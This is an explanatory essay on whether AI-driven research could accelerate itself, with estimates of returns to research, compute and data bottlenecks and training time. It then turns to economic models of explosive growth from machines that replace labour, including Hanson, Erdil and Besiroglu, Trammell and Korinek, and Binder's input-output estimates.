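Researchers can estimate r while people still do the research. If software efficiency and research effort have both been growing steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. If efficiency doubles every year and the number of researchers doubles every two years, r is 2.

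| Software | Estimate of r | Range | Effort for each doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 2.3 times |
| AI models, mainly the cost of running them | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 1.9 times |
| Linear programming, a method of optimisation | 1.1 | not given | 1.9 times |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | 1.6 times |
| Reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error | 1.6 | not given | 1.5 times |
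| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 1.4 times |
| Solvers for logical formulas | 3.5 | not given | 1.2 times |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 | not given | 1.2 times |

The chess estimate comes from Erdil and colleagues (2024), the one for language models from Ho and Whitfill (2025), and the 1.07 from Tadepalli. Eth and Davidson made the estimate for algorithms in general and took the others from the research group Epoch AI. Most of the central values are above 1, but only one of the four ranges, the one for language models, excludes 1.

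Computer chips, one of Thorstad's examples of ideas getting harder to find, have a much higher r. Davidson estimated r at about 7 for computer hardware over its history and about 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, though Eth and Davidson say these figures may be somewhat too high.

Research effort is hard to measure. Epoch AI counted the researchers in each field, but their average quality may have changed as the fields grew. The estimate for algorithms in general is rougher. Eth and Davidson divided the median yearly efficiency gain, 28%, by the growth of American programming jobs and computer science degrees, about 7% a year. Few programmers design new algorithms, so this growth may not match the growth in algorithm research, and Eth and Davidson advise treating the estimate with particular caution.

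Estimates of efficiency disagree even more. Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07 for r assumes that AI models became about 2.5 times as efficient each year while research staff grew about 2.4-fold. The 2.5 is an average of four sources. One of them, based on the falling price of running models at a fixed score on a science test, gives a 3.2-fold gain each year, and using it alone would make r about 1.4. Another gives a gain of only about 9% a year, which would make r about 0.1. The data also cover different periods, since the staff figures start in late 2022 and the price data run from April 2024 to November 2025. In Tadepalli's simulations, acceleration became self-sustaining in none of the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

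Eth and Davidson then adjusted the historical estimates. They thought r might be up to twice as high if they counted improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning, and perhaps twice as high again if they counted new abilities as well as efficiency. Their best guess was therefore about 1 to 4, which they lowered to about 0.5 to 2 for a world in which the number of chips stays fixed. These adjustments are reasonable, but they are judgements rather than measurements, and the final range extends well to either side of 1.

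### Experiments need chips

AI researchers test many of their ideas by training models and comparing the results. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Epoch AI's Josh You that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and 10% for the final training of models. If the number of chips stays fixed, millions of AI systems doing research could come up with ideas much faster than they could test them.

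*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) expresses this problem as an elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If the elasticity is above 1, extra researchers can keep making up for a shortage of chips, but if it is below 1, they soon stop helping. If it is 0.5, and compute and researchers start out equally important, doubling only the number of researchers raises research effort by a third. Multiplying the number by a thousand nearly doubles research effort, and no number of researchers can more than double it.

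If the elasticity is below 1, the loop stalls even if r is high, unless improvements get easier to find as software gets better. If they did, a fixed team of people would keep speeding up without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. If the elasticity is exactly 1, acceleration is possible but harder, because only labour's share of research effort counts. If labour accounts for half of that effort, an r of 1.2 falls to 0.6.

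Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Over that period, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. They found that each 1% rise in pay relative to the price of computing went with a rise of about 2.6% in research compute per employee. This implies an elasticity of about 2.6, at which a shortage of chips would not stop the loop.

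They then tried a model in which progress depends on the number of experiments close in scale to the best current models. As those models grow, each such experiment needs more computing, so cheaper chips don't necessarily allow more experiments. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.1, statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that adding researchers achieves nothing without also running more experiments.

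The data are too poor to choose between the two models. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. You's estimate for the same company and year puts research compute at nine times training compute, though the two figures may cover different things. A wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did. In the second model, the assumption also fixes the number of large experiments in advance, so the result depends on how headcounts and prices moved rather than on any record of experiments. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong".

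The estimate of 2.6 isn't secure either. The headcounts include product and operations staff, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing differently, the estimate dropped to 0.89. They call the results qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, where a shortage of chips does stop the loop.

Eth and Davidson's main reply is that better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. If researchers could train a model like GPT-3 on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments of that size. This helps if such experiments remain informative as the best models improve. But if the useful experiments are always close to the scale of the best current model, the developer can still run only the same number of them, because it uses the better algorithms in that model too.

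Some evidence suggests that small experiments can be enough. OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. But in Whitfill and Wu's second model, a fixed ability to extrapolate from small experiments raises the number of useful experiments only once. For the loop to keep accelerating, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating, and learn as much from a millionth of the computing power as people now learn from a thousandth.

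AI researchers might be able to work around a shortage of computing power, at least for a while. They could catch bugs before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the important results are in, and concentrate on work that needs little computing, such as better prompts and better software around the model. Eth and Davidson expect that these workarounds could keep the loop going, but more slowly.

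The number of chips won't stay fixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year. If that continues, the supply of experiments will grow too. Shortages of electricity or capital could slow this growth, as could politics. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

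### Algorithms that only work at scale

Some of the past progress that researchers attribute to better software may also have depended on more chips. The low figure of 9% a year among Tadepalli's sources comes from Gundlach and colleagues (2025). They retrained older types of model with and without particular innovations, then extrapolated the differences to the computing power of leading models. The innovations they could account for made training 6,930 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Innovations whose benefits grow with scale contributed a factor of 2,700, and everything else a factor of about 2.6.

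Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which a model's capability equals its training compute multiplied by the quality of its algorithms, but quality only counts up to the amount of compute. With 10 units of compute, improving the algorithms from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100. Improving them from 10 to a million adds nothing until the developer gets more compute.

The same past data would then be misleading about what happens when the number of chips stops growing. Eth and Davidson raise a similar worry. Each time computing power grew, researchers could look for algorithms that nobody had been able to try before, and pick the easiest ones first. With a fixed number of chips, they would not keep getting new easy algorithms to find.

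On the other hand, researchers may have developed algorithms for large scales because computing power was growing. They had little reason to look for ways of getting more out of a small or fixed amount, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest they might find some if they looked. Academic researchers, who have far fewer chips, already look for them to some extent. A leading company's fixed stock of chips would also be enormous, so the company could still benefit from new algorithms that work at that scale. An r of 0.1 is therefore probably much too low. It is difficult to tell from history how far the true value lies below the usual estimates, because leading developers have never had to work with a fixed number of chips for long.

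### Data and human judgement

Much of what looks like algorithmic progress may come from better data. Cunningham and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that most of it does, including from better filtering of the text that models first learn from and from improvements in the material used in later training. Filtering is probably a one-time gain, because developers can remove the worst text only once. If the loop ran out of useful data, more researchers and better algorithms might add little.

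Later training looks less limited by data. Much of it takes place in artificial environments where a model attempts tasks and receives a score, and AI systems could help design those environments. Ho and colleagues (2024) argue that most algorithmic progress lets models get more out of the data they have, which would make a shortage less likely. There is little evidence to settle this because AI companies publish almost nothing about what they spend on data.

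The loop could also stall if AI systems write code and run experiments well but lack "taste", the researchers' term for the ability to choose which questions to ask. Human researchers would then remain a bottleneck. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarises a similar argument by the writer Ramez Naam, who pointed in September 2026 to OpenAI data showing that AI could automate only short chunks of the research process.

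METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found a similar limit in an experiment described by Cunningham and colleagues. Its researchers asked AI agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but after a few thousand dollars per run they found hardly any more. Human contributors cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, and their returns diminished much more slowly. The agents' results come from a single run with July 2026 agents, so they are weak evidence about what later systems will do.

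A related problem arises if AI helps with only part of the work. Suppose training a model takes two processes, each of which uses half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces the computing power for that process to zero, training becomes only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows until AI can improve the remaining part too.

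Tadepalli's estimates suggest that the human part of research may be shrinking fast enough to keep the loop from stalling. They rely on METR's "time horizon", which is the length of task an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the lengths of METR's 96 test tasks, Tadepalli calculates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still needs a person. Less than half of the progress came from software, and the rest from more chips. Even so, the return on capability is about 3.5 in the main calculation. The loop needs a return above 1, which occurs in 85% of the simulations. Only 56% pass the corresponding test for efficiency.

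This assumes that longer tasks are harder to automate, which seems least convincing for tasks that depend on judgement. Choosing between two lines of research might take an experienced scientist an hour and still be harder for an AI system than a week of programming. In a more direct test by Anthropic, its Claude Mythos Preview model made better AI research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for its 2025 models, according to Cunningham and colleagues. If that trend continues, judgement won't hold up the research loop for long.

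The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also doubts that judgement will remain a barrier. In a passage Smith quotes, Patel compares AI research to mathematics, where AI improved very quickly because it could check its answers and practise thousands of times. He argues that AI research likewise rewards persistence and the ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields. The comparison works well for tasks such as making code run faster, but it is weaker for new ways to train large models. A computer can check a proof with little computing power, whereas checking a new training method may take a large experiment. So even an AI with excellent judgement may still need more chips to run its experiments.

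### The time it takes to train a new model

The months it takes to train a powerful model add to Ord's generation time and so limit the loop's speed.

Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. If better algorithms made training 30 times as efficient, a developer could train the next model in a third of the time and use the remaining tenfold gain to make it more capable. If each run is somewhat shorter than the last, training time needn't stop progress from accelerating. Developers would also have a strong reason to hurry, since a model that took months to train might be out of date before it was finished.

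Shortening training runs makes the next generation of AI researchers less capable than it could have been. A 30-fold gain is about five doublings, and cutting the training time to a third uses up more than one and a half of them. If r is 3, the loop can probably still accelerate. If r is only slightly above 1, keeping progress fast enough may take the whole gain, leaving none for shorter runs. Eth and Davidson conclude that retraining would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent one, but they regard the question as open.

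### One trip round the loop

All these bottlenecks affect the same thing, which is how much further improvement a more capable AI system produces. Cunningham and colleagues try to measure this directly. In their model, AI capabilities accelerate without any more chips or human researchers if the product of three elasticities is greater than 1:

return to research × effect of capabilities on research effort × effect of efficiency on capabilities > 1

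The first elasticity is the return to research, r. The second is the percentage by which research effort rises when AI capabilities rise by 1%, and the third is the percentage by which capabilities rise when algorithms become 1% more efficient. Multiplied together, they give the further improvement that a 1% gain in capabilities brings after one trip round the loop. A bottleneck lowers one of the three numbers, so the condition can hold for some time and then fail.

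Cunningham and colleagues measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines models' results on many tests into a single score. One point is a small step. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, and 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025.

They assume that algorithmic efficiency, research staff and computing power for experiments have all been tripling every year, which makes r, the return to research, about 1. They estimate the effect of efficiency on capabilities from how models' scores rise with the computing power used to train them, and get about 6.5, which means that doubling the computing power adds about four and a half points. The estimate assumes that better algorithms raise the score in the same way as more chips, but Gundlach and colleagues' results cast doubt on that assumption.

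Since 1 × 6.5 × 0.15 is about 1, the remaining elasticity has to be at least 0.15 for progress to become self-sustaining, which means each extra point on the index has to raise research effort by about 15%. Anthropic would meet this condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research at least 15% more productive.

No one has measured this number directly, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate it roughly. In early 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made software engineers faster, and one found that it slowed them down. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, below the 15% that the loop needs. At 15%, the same 16 points would have made research roughly ten times as productive.

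The true figure is probably lower than 9%. The fourfold gain is the employees' own estimate, and technical workers in METR's 2026 survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain would give about 4% per point. The survey also covered people's own work, while research depends on computing power as well. If an engineer writes code four times as fast but waits just as long for experiments, the productivity of research as a whole rises less than fourfold.

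But 9% is an average over more than a year, and each point's effect has probably been rising. Cunningham and colleagues point out that moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If the gain per point rose steadily from zero over those 16 points, and the total gain was fourfold, the most recent point would be worth about 17%, which is above the threshold. With a twofold total, it would be worth about 9%.

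The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of algorithmic progress that range from 1.5-fold a year, for small models, to tenfold a year, for all kinds of software improvement combined. If efficiency had been growing tenfold a year while research effort tripled, r would be about 2.1 and each point would need to add only about 7%, so the existing 9% would be enough. At 1.5-fold a year, each point would need to add more than 40%. The recent surge in AI coding may also have made research effort grow faster than they assume, which would lower r. Their conclusion that progress isn't yet self-sustaining is reasonable on their central figures, but other published figures could reverse it.

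It also doesn't settle what happens once AI can do all the research. Multiplying 0.09 by 6.5 gives about 0.6, so even if the fourfold figure is right, a 1% gain in efficiency currently raises research effort by about 0.6%, whereas the growth law for fully automated research assumes a rise of 1%. The loop could therefore be too weak to sustain itself today but become strong enough as people do less of the work, provided computing power for experiments doesn't hold it back.

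In November 2026, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reached a more sceptical conclusion from data on research spending. In Smith's summary, they argue that AI progress has accelerated, but each unit of progress has cost more than the last. They also estimated an economic model of the research loop and found that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

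Spending is a useful check because it includes chips as well as people. But spending can rise because companies use more researchers and chips or because they pay more for each, and only greater use shows that research has become harder. Cunningham and colleagues note that no existing price index can separate these two causes for AI research, where computing gets cheaper quickly and wages don't. An explosion is still possible when the cost per unit of progress rises, as long as each doubling takes less than twice as much research as the last.

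## How machines that replace labour could speed up the whole economy

Even if the research loop stalls at roughly human level, the economic loop could still run, because it needs only machines that can do people's work. Relying on people for that work holds growth back.

In the standard growth model, an economy's output depends on its technology, its capital (machines, buildings, roads and other equipment) and its labour. A common version is

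output = technology × capital^(1/3) × labour^(2/3)

Doubling both capital and labour doubles output, but doubling capital alone raises output by only 26%, because the same number of workers have to run twice as many machines.

Suppose an economy produces a third of a unit of output a year for each unit of capital, invests 30% of its output and loses 5% of its capital to wear and tear. Investment adds 10% to the capital stock in the first year, for net growth of 5%. But output per unit of capital falls as capital accumulates. By the time the stock is 2.8 times its original size, it has halved to a sixth, investment only just replaces what wears out, and growth stops. Output is then 41% higher than at the start. The economists Trammell and Korinek (2023) explain in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the theory, that rich countries have kept growing since the Industrial Revolution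 by developing technology that makes each worker more productive, at about 2% a year.

### Labour that can be manufactured

Now suppose that robots and software can do everything workers do. They are equipment, so the economy can build more of them. Doubling the capital stock then doubles the workforce too, so output per unit of capital no longer falls. In the example, growth stays at 5% a year instead of falling towards zero.

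That is faster than most rich countries grow, but it isn't explosive. The growth rate depends on how much each unit of capital produces. If each unit produces one unit of output a year instead of a third, investment adds 30% to the capital stock, wear and tear still removes 5%, and the economy grows by 25% a year, doubling about every three years. To grow by 30% a year, it would have to invest 35% of its output.

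Either way, the growth rate is constant. It rises only if technology improves, so that each machine produces more. If output per unit of capital rose by 2% a year from a starting value of one, growth would go from 25% to 55% a year within 35 years, and would keep rising. Output would still be finite on every date, and would become infinite by a particular date only if growth also sped up technological progress, for instance because a larger economy does more research.

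### Hanson's models

The economist Robin Hanson at first argued, in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), that a single new technology was unlikely to cause very fast growth, because it would have to raise the return on the worst investment anyone makes, and so improve almost every kind of capital. Most technologies run into bottlenecks. If generating electricity cost almost nothing, for example, the economy would gain little at first, because most of what consumers pay for electricity goes on transporting it.

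Machine labour is a better candidate than most, since almost all production uses labour. Four months later, Hanson announced a model of it, *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*. A later draft, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, gives the details. In the simplest version, labour is the sum of human workers and machines that can substitute for them. The exponents in the production function are 0.25 for labour, 0.02 for ordinary computers and 0.5 for all other capital, including education. They add up to 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by only 71%. Hanson chose such strong diminishing returns to keep the results conservative.

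The population grows by 1.5% a year, general technology improves by 1% a year, and the price of computers halves every two years. While computers are too expensive to replace people, the economy grows by 4.3% a year and doubles every 16 years. Once they are cheap enough, labour's 0.25 belongs to an input that gets cheaper as fast as computers do, rather than one that grows as slowly as the human population. Growth rises to 45% a year, and the economy doubles every 18 months.

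About nine-tenths of that 45% comes from falling computer prices. If prices stopped falling when machines took over, the same formula would give growth of about 4.3%, no faster than before. Hanson's tenfold speed-up therefore depends on hardware continuing to improve at the pace of the 1990s. This dependence comes from the diminishing returns in his model. In the earlier example, where doubling every input doubles output, machines can sustain fast growth without getting any cheaper.

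In another version of the model, technology improves with experience, so faster growth also means faster progress. Hanson set the strength of this effect to reproduce the familiar 16-year doubling time. Lowering the exponent on human labour from 0.25 to 0.241, and raising the exponent on machines by the same amount, then cuts the doubling time to 13 months. At 0.24, steady growth is impossible and the growth rate rises forever. The model is too sensitive to be a good guide to when growth would take off, but it shows how close an ordinary-looking economy could be to endlessly accelerating growth if learning from experience is as strong as Hanson assumed.

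A more realistic version has many types of job, and people's advantage over computers varies between them. Computers take over jobs in order, from the smallest human advantage to the largest, so machine intelligence has no single date of invention. The change can still be quick. Suppose people's advantage is three times as large in a job three-quarters of the way up this ranking as in one a quarter of the way up. If computer prices halve every two years and output per person grows by 22% a year, machines go from doing a quarter of the types of job to three-quarters in four years. Wages rise at first, because cheap computers make the remaining human work more valuable. Eventually wages can fall as fast as computer prices, although people who own capital may still get richer.

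Machines could speed up the economy in this way without being better than people at anything, as long as they cost less. One technology Hanson had in mind was the "upload", a computer simulation of a particular human brain that would be about as clever as the original.

### Three drivers of explosive growth

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives three reasons to expect growth of 30% a year or more.

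The best-supported route combines machine labour with research. Figures that Bloom and colleagues published in 2020 imply that r, the return to research, is about 0.32 for the American economy as a whole. At that level, research alone would be far too weak to keep growth accelerating. But in an automated economy, 1% more machines produce about 1% more output directly, and some of those machines also do research, which eventually adds about another 0.32%. The elasticity of the whole loop is therefore about 1.32, and growth accelerates when it is above 1. Each doubling of output takes about 80% as long as the one before, so if the first takes three years, all the doublings together would take about 15 years.

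In general, growth accelerates if the direct return to more machines and the return to research add up to more than 1. If the return to research, r, is 0.32, the direct return has to be above 0.68. The direct return should be close to 1 if the economy can copy every factory and the robots that staff it, but it would be lower if land, energy or something else were hard to copy. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this argument moderately strong. They accept that a larger workforce would be less certain to lead to explosive growth under other theories, such as those that explain growth by a country's institutions.

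Their second driver needs no technological progress. If machine workers are cheap enough, an economy can add them so quickly that growth in the workforce alone raises output by 30% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu based the price of a machine worker on an estimate that a human brain performs about 10^15 calculations a second. That much computing power cost about $15,000 at 2023 hardware prices. In their model, an economy could reach explosive growth at that price by investing about 20% of its output, which many countries already do.

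The weakest part of Erdil and Besiroglu's argument is its estimate of what the machines would cost. If matching a brain takes ten times as much computation as they assume, the economy would have to invest everything it produces. They also left out the cost of robot bodies. Adding $30,000 per worker for a body would raise the required investment from 20% to about 43% of output. But computing keeps getting cheaper, and the number of chips is growing fast. Trammell and Korinek calculate that, with software as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, and that this capacity has been doubling about every ten months. At that rate, the number of virtual researchers would reach 165 million, the size of the American workforce, in a little over three years.

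The third driver is a one-off jump in output. Automation might raise output many times over even if it never changed the long-run growth rate, and a tenfold rise within eight or nine years would count as explosive growth while it lasted. The size of the jump depends heavily on which tasks machines can't do. Jones and Tonetti, for example, stress that tasks that depend on slowly improving human labour still limit output.

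In these arguments, explosive growth starts with AI that can replace an ordinary worker. For the second driver, Erdil and Besiroglu assume AI workers "as productive as the average US worker", but they think superhuman intelligence would make explosive growth more likely because it would help find ways around bottlenecks.

They considered nine counterarguments and judged each unlikely or very unlikely to prevent explosive growth. Regulation is one of the more serious ones. Training and running AI takes large data centres, which governments can find and restrict. But the countries that allowed automation would gain enormously, and past attempts to hold back valuable technology have often failed. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England restricted the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery, but smugglers still got workers, machines and blueprints out of the country.

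Automation might also be slow. If physical work turned out to be much harder to automate than office work, the gains could take many decades to arrive. A ten-thousandfold rise in output over 80 years would average only about 12% growth a year. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that the delay would be so long, and they point out that the last tasks to be automated would bring the largest gains, because they would be limiting everything else. AI that is too unreliable to work without supervision would have much the same effect as slow automation.

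Some essential input might also be unable to multiply as machines do. This happened in the past when population stopped keeping pace with output. From that single case, Erdil and Besiroglu estimate a 40% chance that another bottleneck will appear before growth becomes ten times as fast. They then lower this figure because the obvious candidates, land and energy, seem to leave plenty of room. Built-up land covers about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, and people use a tiny fraction of the energy in sunlight. A hundredfold increase in land and energy use would allow more than 17 years of growth at 30% a year.

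Overall, they consider explosive growth this century about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all work. This estimate is a judgement based on weighing nine overlapping objections, not a calculation. Someone who trusts the growth models less outside the conditions in which economists have tested them could reasonably give a lower probability.

### Which work the machines take over

Trammell and Korinek sort the possibilities by whether machines take over production, research or both. In production, machines could speed up growth without being perfect replacements for workers. But the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which appears to be 1 or lower today, would have to rise above 1. Adding machines could then keep raising output even if the number of workers stayed the same.

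| What machines take over | Further condition | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Technology stays the same | Faster, at a constant rate |
| Production | Technology improves steadily | The rate keeps rising, but output never becomes infinite |
| Production | Technology improves steadily, and natural resources earn a fixed share of income | Much faster, at a constant rate |
| Research | r is below 1 | Somewhat faster |
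| Research | r is above 1 | Output reaches infinity at a finite date |
| Both | r is greater than natural resources' share of income | Output reaches infinity at a finite date |

The resource condition matters because no economy can manufacture land. Suppose natural resources always earn 5% of income, slightly more than they do now. Better technology raises output, some of the extra output goes into machines, and these raise output again. This feedback appears in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, where long-run growth equals the rate of technological progress divided by one minus capital's share of income. If technology improves by 1% a year and capital earns a third of income, the economy grows by 1.5% a year. If machines take over labour's share and capital earns 95%, the economy grows by 20% a year, about 13 times as fast. Scarce land still stops growth from accelerating forever.

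Automating research alone has a much less certain effect on growth. If r is a third, automating research but not production would raise long-run growth only from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. A burst of rapid progress could come first, as more computing power went into research. In Trammell and Korinek's review, automating ordinary production is therefore the more reliable way to speed up growth, and the machines need less intellectual ability to do it.

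Machines may be able to speed up the whole economy without doing most jobs. Suppose they could build more machines without help, while people still did two-thirds of the work of producing food, clothes and other consumer goods. If the stock of machines grew by 25% a year, consumption could grow by about 8% a year, and workers would keep the same share of income. This result holds only if workers and machines can replace each other to a particular degree. If machines were harder to substitute for workers, the supply of labour would limit consumption even as machines multiplied.

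Machines could eventually replace workers even if they are expensive at first. Suppose engineers can build a robot that does everything a worker does, but it costs far more than the worker earns. As ordinary technological progress raises wages, the robot eventually becomes the cheaper choice, even if nobody improves it. Trammell and Korinek conclude that full automation is likely at some point if such machines can be built at all, however expensive, and wages keep rising.

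### How fast the machines could copy themselves

These models don't show how much an automated economy would produce per unit of capital. In the earlier example, that ratio made the difference between 5% and 25% growth. The American economy today produces about 0.4 units of output a year for each unit of capital, based on figures in Erdil and Besiroglu and in Trammell and Korinek. But much of that capital is housing, offices and shops, which don't help make more machines.

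In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimated how fast an automated economy could grow, using the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, to within a couple of percentage points. Also in the 1930s, John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything. Binder applied this calculation to the 2017 tables, replacing workers with robots and computers but otherwise keeping that year's production methods. The estimate assumes no superintelligence and no new technology beyond what automation requires.

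Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives the results step by step, and each row below includes the costs in the rows above it.

| Costs included | Doubling time with factories run as they are now | Doubling time with factories run around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 14 months | 10 months |
| Robots and computing | 15 months | 11 months |
| Costlier mining and energy | 16 months | 12 months |
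| Transport and construction delays | 18 months | 14 months |
| Some output goes to consumption | 36 months | 26 months |

In the earlier example, reinvesting everything would give growth of 28% a year if each unit of capital produced a third of a unit of output, and 95% if it produced one unit. Binder's estimates, before subtracting consumption, fall between these two rates. They are far above what today's economy could achieve because the fastest-growing economy would have a very different mix of output, with machinery making up 17% instead of 1% and construction 20% instead of 5%.

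Robots add little to the doubling time because Binder expects them to be cheap. A humanoid robot uses parts much like those of a car, so Binder assumes that mass production would bring the cost down to $30,000. A robot that replaced $30-an-hour labour around the clock would then pay for itself in six weeks. Binder writes that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips wouldn't affect growth significantly. This is hard to reconcile with the series. With factories run as they are now, such an increase lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 to 2.1 years, so growth would still be explosive but only a little over half as fast.

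The machines in this economy would mostly have to do construction, machining and assembly. As Binder points out, whether AI can replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters doesn't affect how fast this economy can grow, so its growth is not the same as growth in GDP or living standards. Binder measures physical output and doesn't try to convert it into GDP, because prices would change too much. Because the calculation holds technology fixed, growth jumps to a much higher rate but doesn't accelerate afterwards.

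### Getting there from today's economy

Today's economy makes too few machines to grow this fast immediately. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the transition sector by sector, assuming that people's consumption never falls below its present level. Machinery and metal production can double within months because they start small. Electricity and other utilities are the slowest of the essential sectors because they are already large and power stations require a lot of capital.

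If factories ran around the clock and new equipment started work immediately, utilities would double in 2.4 years and double again 1.4 years later. With half a year allowed for construction and half of output reinvested, the first doubling would take 4.3 years and the second another 2.3. Much of the delay comes from rebuilding the economy around machine-making, so saving more than about 70% of output doesn't help, because the machinery and construction industries can't use the extra money.

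The transition can happen with only part of the country taking part. In a simpler model, investors put as little as 0.1% of GDP a year into a separate group of automated factories that reinvest everything they produce, and total output doubles in about 12 years.

All this assumes that the first robots appear on schedule. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) examines that first stage, when people still manage the factories and build the robots. Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Production has been doubling every six months, but from a tiny base, and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China if cost is not a constraint, and usually two years or more in the West.

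Most parts of a humanoid robot are plentiful except the precision reducer, a gearbox that lets a small motor lift a heavy limb. Each robot needs 20 to 40 reducers, and current world output is enough for only about 500,000 robots a year. Denain and Rivière think that if demand surged at the end of 2027, manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well.

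In Binder's transition model, the number of robots passes 20 million after about four years. That seems optimistic but not absurd compared with these figures, particularly if robots soon start helping to build factories. But the model starts with a mature automated economy, and a real economy would need time to set up its first production lines.

### Materials, energy and time

Metals look like a minor constraint. Binder expects that as the best ores ran out over the first several doublings, mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc would need two to three times as much capital per tonne. Together with smaller increases for iron and other ores, this would lower the growth rate of 0.79 a year by only about 0.02.

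Oil is a larger problem. People have already extracted roughly half of all recoverable oil, and building an economy four times as large with today's methods would use up most of the rest. Coal could last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. An economy would double in about 18 months on solar power with batteries and about 17 months on nuclear power, compared with 11 months on cheap fossil fuels. The solar figure includes only four hours of battery storage. In the discussion of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a reader objected that this was far too little for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed. A realistic solar economy would therefore grow more slowly than estimated.

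Another reader thought advanced chips might be the real bottleneck, because the industry that makes them is extremely complex and takes years to expand. Binder replied that chips make up only a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, but admitted not having looked into it in detail. The method is generally weak at detecting such bottlenecks because its tables combine many products into each industry. An input such as a precision reducer or a machine for printing chips can hold up everything even though it makes up little of the total cost.

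The time it takes to build things matters more as growth speeds up. In a simple model from the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, each unit of capital produces a fixed amount of new capital, which starts work only after a delay. Then

growth rate = output per unit of capital × e^(−growth rate × delay)

If each unit of capital produces one unit of output a year and there is no delay, the growth rate is 1 a year and the economy doubles about every eight months. A half-year delay lowers the rate to 0.70. With the same delay, making machines ten times as productive raises the rate only to about 2.65, which is less than four times as high.

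Even so, existing technology leaves room for improvement. Without people, factories would need no offices, canteens or driver's cabs. Machines that last 30 years would make little sense in an economy that doubles every year, so manufacturers could build cheaper ones that wear out sooner. Some older methods might also return. A steel mill in 1947 used more workers and less machinery than a modern one, which would be an advantage if robots made labour cheap. Binder estimates that such changes would give a doubling time of four to eight months, but warns that several of the effects are highly uncertain.

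In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss far shorter doubling times, including the case for one week. They describe an industrial explosion in which AI first directs human workers, then robots and factories reproduce themselves without people, and finally machines build things atom by atom. According to the formula above, if new equipment took a month to start work, machines would have to produce output worth as much as themselves about twice a day for the economy to double every week.

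## Why doing most tasks may not be enough

The economy Binder describes can double within a year or two because machines do all of its work. Economy-wide machine superiority is a weaker condition because it covers most paid tasks, not all of them. Whether that is enough for very fast growth depends on how much the economy relies on the remaining tasks.

### Baumol's cost disease

In 1967 the economist William Baumol pointed out that industries with fast-rising productivity, such as farming, often shrink as a share of the economy, while industries that improve slowly, including many services, take up a growing share. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

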